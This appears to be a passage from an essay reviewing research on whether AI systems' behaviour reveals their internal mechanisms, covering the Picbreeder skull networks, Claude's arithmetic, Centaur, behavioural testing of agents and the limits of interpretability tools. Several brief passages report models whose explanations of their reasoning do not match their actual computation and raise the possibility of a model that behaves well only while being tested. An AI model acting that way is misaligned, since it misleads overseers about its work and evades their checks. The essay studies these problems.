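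### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks with a much larger internal difference. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. Computing the colour of every point in a frame produces a picture, in this case a skull.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same architecture, gave it new random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual method in deep learning, and the two pictures look identical.

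Because each neuron also gives a value for every point, Kumar and colleagues could draw what it computes as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the intermediate pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves match only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas such changes in the trained network just distorted the picture.

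Kumar and colleagues call the trained network an "imposter". They describe its knowledge as fractured, because separate parts of the network handle the two sides of the skull, and entangled, because one change affects things that ought to be independent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can match in every observation and still give different results when someone intervenes on them.

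Testing more points inside the frame cannot distinguish the imposter from the other network, since the picture already shows their outputs for every point there. A behaviourist could test both networks on a point outside the frame, where training did not directly constrain the colour. The colours there might well differ, which would mean the networks had different dispositions all along. But if they still matched, only looking inside the networks or changing their weights would reveal the difference.

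The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient descent. People on Picbreeder chose networks generation after generation for the offspring they produced, which favours networks that change in orderly ways, whereas the gradient-descent network was trained only to match one finished picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that other uses of gradient descent might give better results. They also considered whether the disorder was an artefact of looking at one neuron at a time, but changing many weights together in random directions produced the same contrast.

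They care about the difference mainly because they expect an organised network to learn something new, such as another face, more easily. If so, the difference would eventually appear in behaviour, and a behavioural definition that includes learning could take account of it. However, the weight changes are only indirect evidence of easier learning, because they were made by hand rather than learned from examples.

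Large language models may have similar faults. Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3, a 2020 model, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. This suggests that it did not use one general method to add. A few extra questions exposed the problem here, but Kumar and colleagues warn that a larger model could pass every such test and still have separate mechanisms for pencils and chickens. Although the skull shows that this is possible, passing the tests is not evidence that a model still has the fault.

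### How Claude adds, and how it explains its answer

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum's rough size, and the other works out its last digit exactly. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 can only be 95. Part of the second path resembles a small lookup table. A review of Anthropic's full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, describes a feature that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

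When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but it isn't the one Anthropic found inside the model. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to describe addition from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance.

Asking Claude for its method therefore does not reveal the difference, and neither do its correct answers, but its mistakes might. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is ten too low, whereas a system that estimates the size of the sum badly could be ten too low or ten too high. A large enough set of errors could provide evidence for one account over the other, but this test would not work on a model that made no errors.

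This is a warning about the think-aloud protocols that Newell and Simon used and the process audits that Richardson and colleagues propose. Claude's report would match a schoolchild's protocol very well, but for the wrong reason. Richardson and colleagues recognise the general problem, citing evidence that models' written reasoning often does not reflect the computation behind their answers, and that larger models' reasoning can be less faithful than that of smaller ones.

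Other models seem to add by different methods, or researchers have described similar methods differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and propose that the models add by the Clock algorithm. This may be compatible with Anthropic's account, because the position around the helix could track a number's last digit and the height could track its approximate size.

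The interpretability company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 back to February. Many people would instead count through the months or picture them in a circle. They would get the same answer, but someone who counts should take longer for eleven months than for two, while the model does the calculation in a single pass. If response times count as behaviour, they could distinguish the model from a person who counts.

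### Predicting people without working like them

Centaur was meant to match human behaviour much more broadly. Marcel Binz and colleagues made it by training an existing language model further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. According to Richardson and colleagues, it predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks.

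Some critics then made small changes to a task's wording that altered its meaning for people but not for Centaur, and the model's predictions no longer matched people's choices. Others removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur often still fit the choices of people who had read the real instructions. A model that understood an instruction to lose as much money as possible in a gambling task, for example, would predict very different choices. But a model that based its predictions on other cues, such as patterns in a person's earlier choices, might not need the instructions.

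Another analysis compared measures of process as well as choices. Centaur behaved more like people than agents built on the most capable models did, but it was still distinguishable from people. Training a model directly on the process measures made it more like people on the tasks in the training data, but helped little on new tasks.

Richardson and colleagues rate Centaur as at most weakly equivalent to people. The critics' results suggest that it is not even weakly equivalent, because its outputs differ from people's when the wording changes. Centaur is good evidence that a model can predict people very well without working as they do. But it is not an example of two systems with the same dispositions and different mechanisms, since a behaviourist could have discovered the mismatch by asking different questions.

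### Tests that reveal a strategy

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, think that most evaluations of AI agents include too few of these questions. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening for shared values and the other by making threats. The discount doesn't distinguish them, but a transcript would, and so would a change in the situation, such as a supplier who cannot be intimidated. Cherep and colleagues want researchers to study AI agents as biologists study animals, by systematically varying the environment and inferring the strategy from what the agents do.

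In several studies, equal scores concealed different behaviour. Seyde and colleagues restricted a controller to applying either full power or none. It scored as well as ordinary controllers on standard simulated tasks, but such abrupt movements could damage a real robot. Raffin and colleagues compared walking controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning with a simple oscillator that repeats a rhythm without using sensor data. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse, while the oscillator's performance did not change.

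These examples are strong evidence against judging an agent by a single score. They also support the behaviourist's view, because apparent differences in mechanism often turn out to be differences in what the systems would do. But the tests worked because the agents had different policies. If two agents shared a policy, as the skull networks do within the frame, no change to the environment could make them behave differently.

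Researchers can test only a tiny sample of the situations that a language-model agent might face. Cherep and colleagues quote the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning that failing to find an ability in an animal does not prove that the animal lacks it, since the experiment may be at fault. Researchers can also make the reverse error, because an agent may use a sensible strategy in every test and a different one in situations that nobody thought to test. Cherep and colleagues therefore present behavioural tests as a complement to interpretability.

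### Whether findings inside a model show understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that what researchers have found inside language models makes it increasingly hard to dismiss them as mere imitators. They take understanding to consist largely in grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels of it:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. A model might use the same internal feature for the name of a bridge, a description of it and a photograph.
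- Understanding the state of the world connects such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, so that the model no longer has to memorise each one.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then set its activation to ten times the normal maximum. When they asked Claude about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature helps cause what the model says and does not merely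 accompany the topic.

Anthropic's later study offers similar evidence. When asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness, then translated the result. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

The small arithmetic networks illustrate principled understanding well. Some of them memorise their training examples for a long time and then suddenly begin to answer new questions correctly, which researchers call "grokking". The network usually becomes simpler when this happens, whereas a lookup machine such as Blockhead would have to grow to answer more questions. Beckmann and Queloz therefore see grokking as evidence that training to predict an answer can produce something very different from Blockhead. The symbolic mechanisms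 that other researchers have found in language models support the same conclusion.

This is a strong reply to anyone who infers that a model has no understanding simply because it was trained to predict the next token. It is weaker as an argument that the model does understand, for two reasons. First, the bridge experiment forced a feature to ten times its maximum, which shows that the feature can affect the output but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary conversation.

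The other reason comes from the skull example. Kumar and colleagues could reply that finding an orderly feature does not show that the rest of the model's knowledge is orderly. A model might have a good general feature for the number seven but use unrelated mechanisms to add pencils and to add chickens. Somebody who inspected only the feature would credit the model with more understanding of arithmetic than it has.

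Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models run many mechanisms in parallel, including memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and more sophisticated mechanisms. They propose asking which mechanism performs a particular task, rather than how much language models understand in general. This makes their view easier to defend but less useful for defining intelligence by mechanism, because such a definition would need a rule for combining many verdicts about particular tasks into one verdict about the model.

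### The limits of interpretability as evidence

Researchers can rely on such verdicts only if they can trust their tools. Many of the features that Beckmann and Queloz discuss come from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, lists known faults of sparse autoencoders, including features that never become active, features that duplicate one another, single concepts that split into several features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. If two runs on the same model give different lists of its concepts, at least some of those concepts probably come from the tool rather than the model.

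Probes have a related weakness. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some fact, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that because researchers choose what the probe looks for, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. Even when the information is in the network, the network may not use it. Researchers can check by altering the activity and seeing whether the output changes as expected. But Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm can pass such checks if the map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables is complicated enough.

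Research on how networks learn modular addition gives a further reason for caution. The networks studied have a single attention layer and 3,481 possible inputs, and researchers had complete access to them. It still took about two years for other researchers to conclude that "Clock" and "Pizza" were versions of one algorithm, and later work could revise that conclusion too. An account of how a model with hundreds of billions of weights writes a legal argument deserves much less confidence.

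Most of the detailed findings concern small or superseded models and narrow tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an opposite. Barez and colleagues describe a growing gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They say it is unclear whether current methods can address failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. Outsiders often cannot apply these methods to companies' best models, because the companies keep the weights private.

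If altering part of a model changes its answers in a specific, predicted way, and control alterations do not, that part very probably contributes to those answers. Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because researchers may have looked for the wrong thing.

Comparisons with people are even harder because, as Beckmann and Queloz note, researchers can measure, copy and alter a language model's computations in ways that are impossible with a brain. Anthropic could trace how Claude got 95, but nobody can yet trace a schoolchild's neurons in the same detail to see whether the child carries the 1. Anyone who claims that the child and the model add differently is therefore comparing the model's internal computations with what the child says and does.
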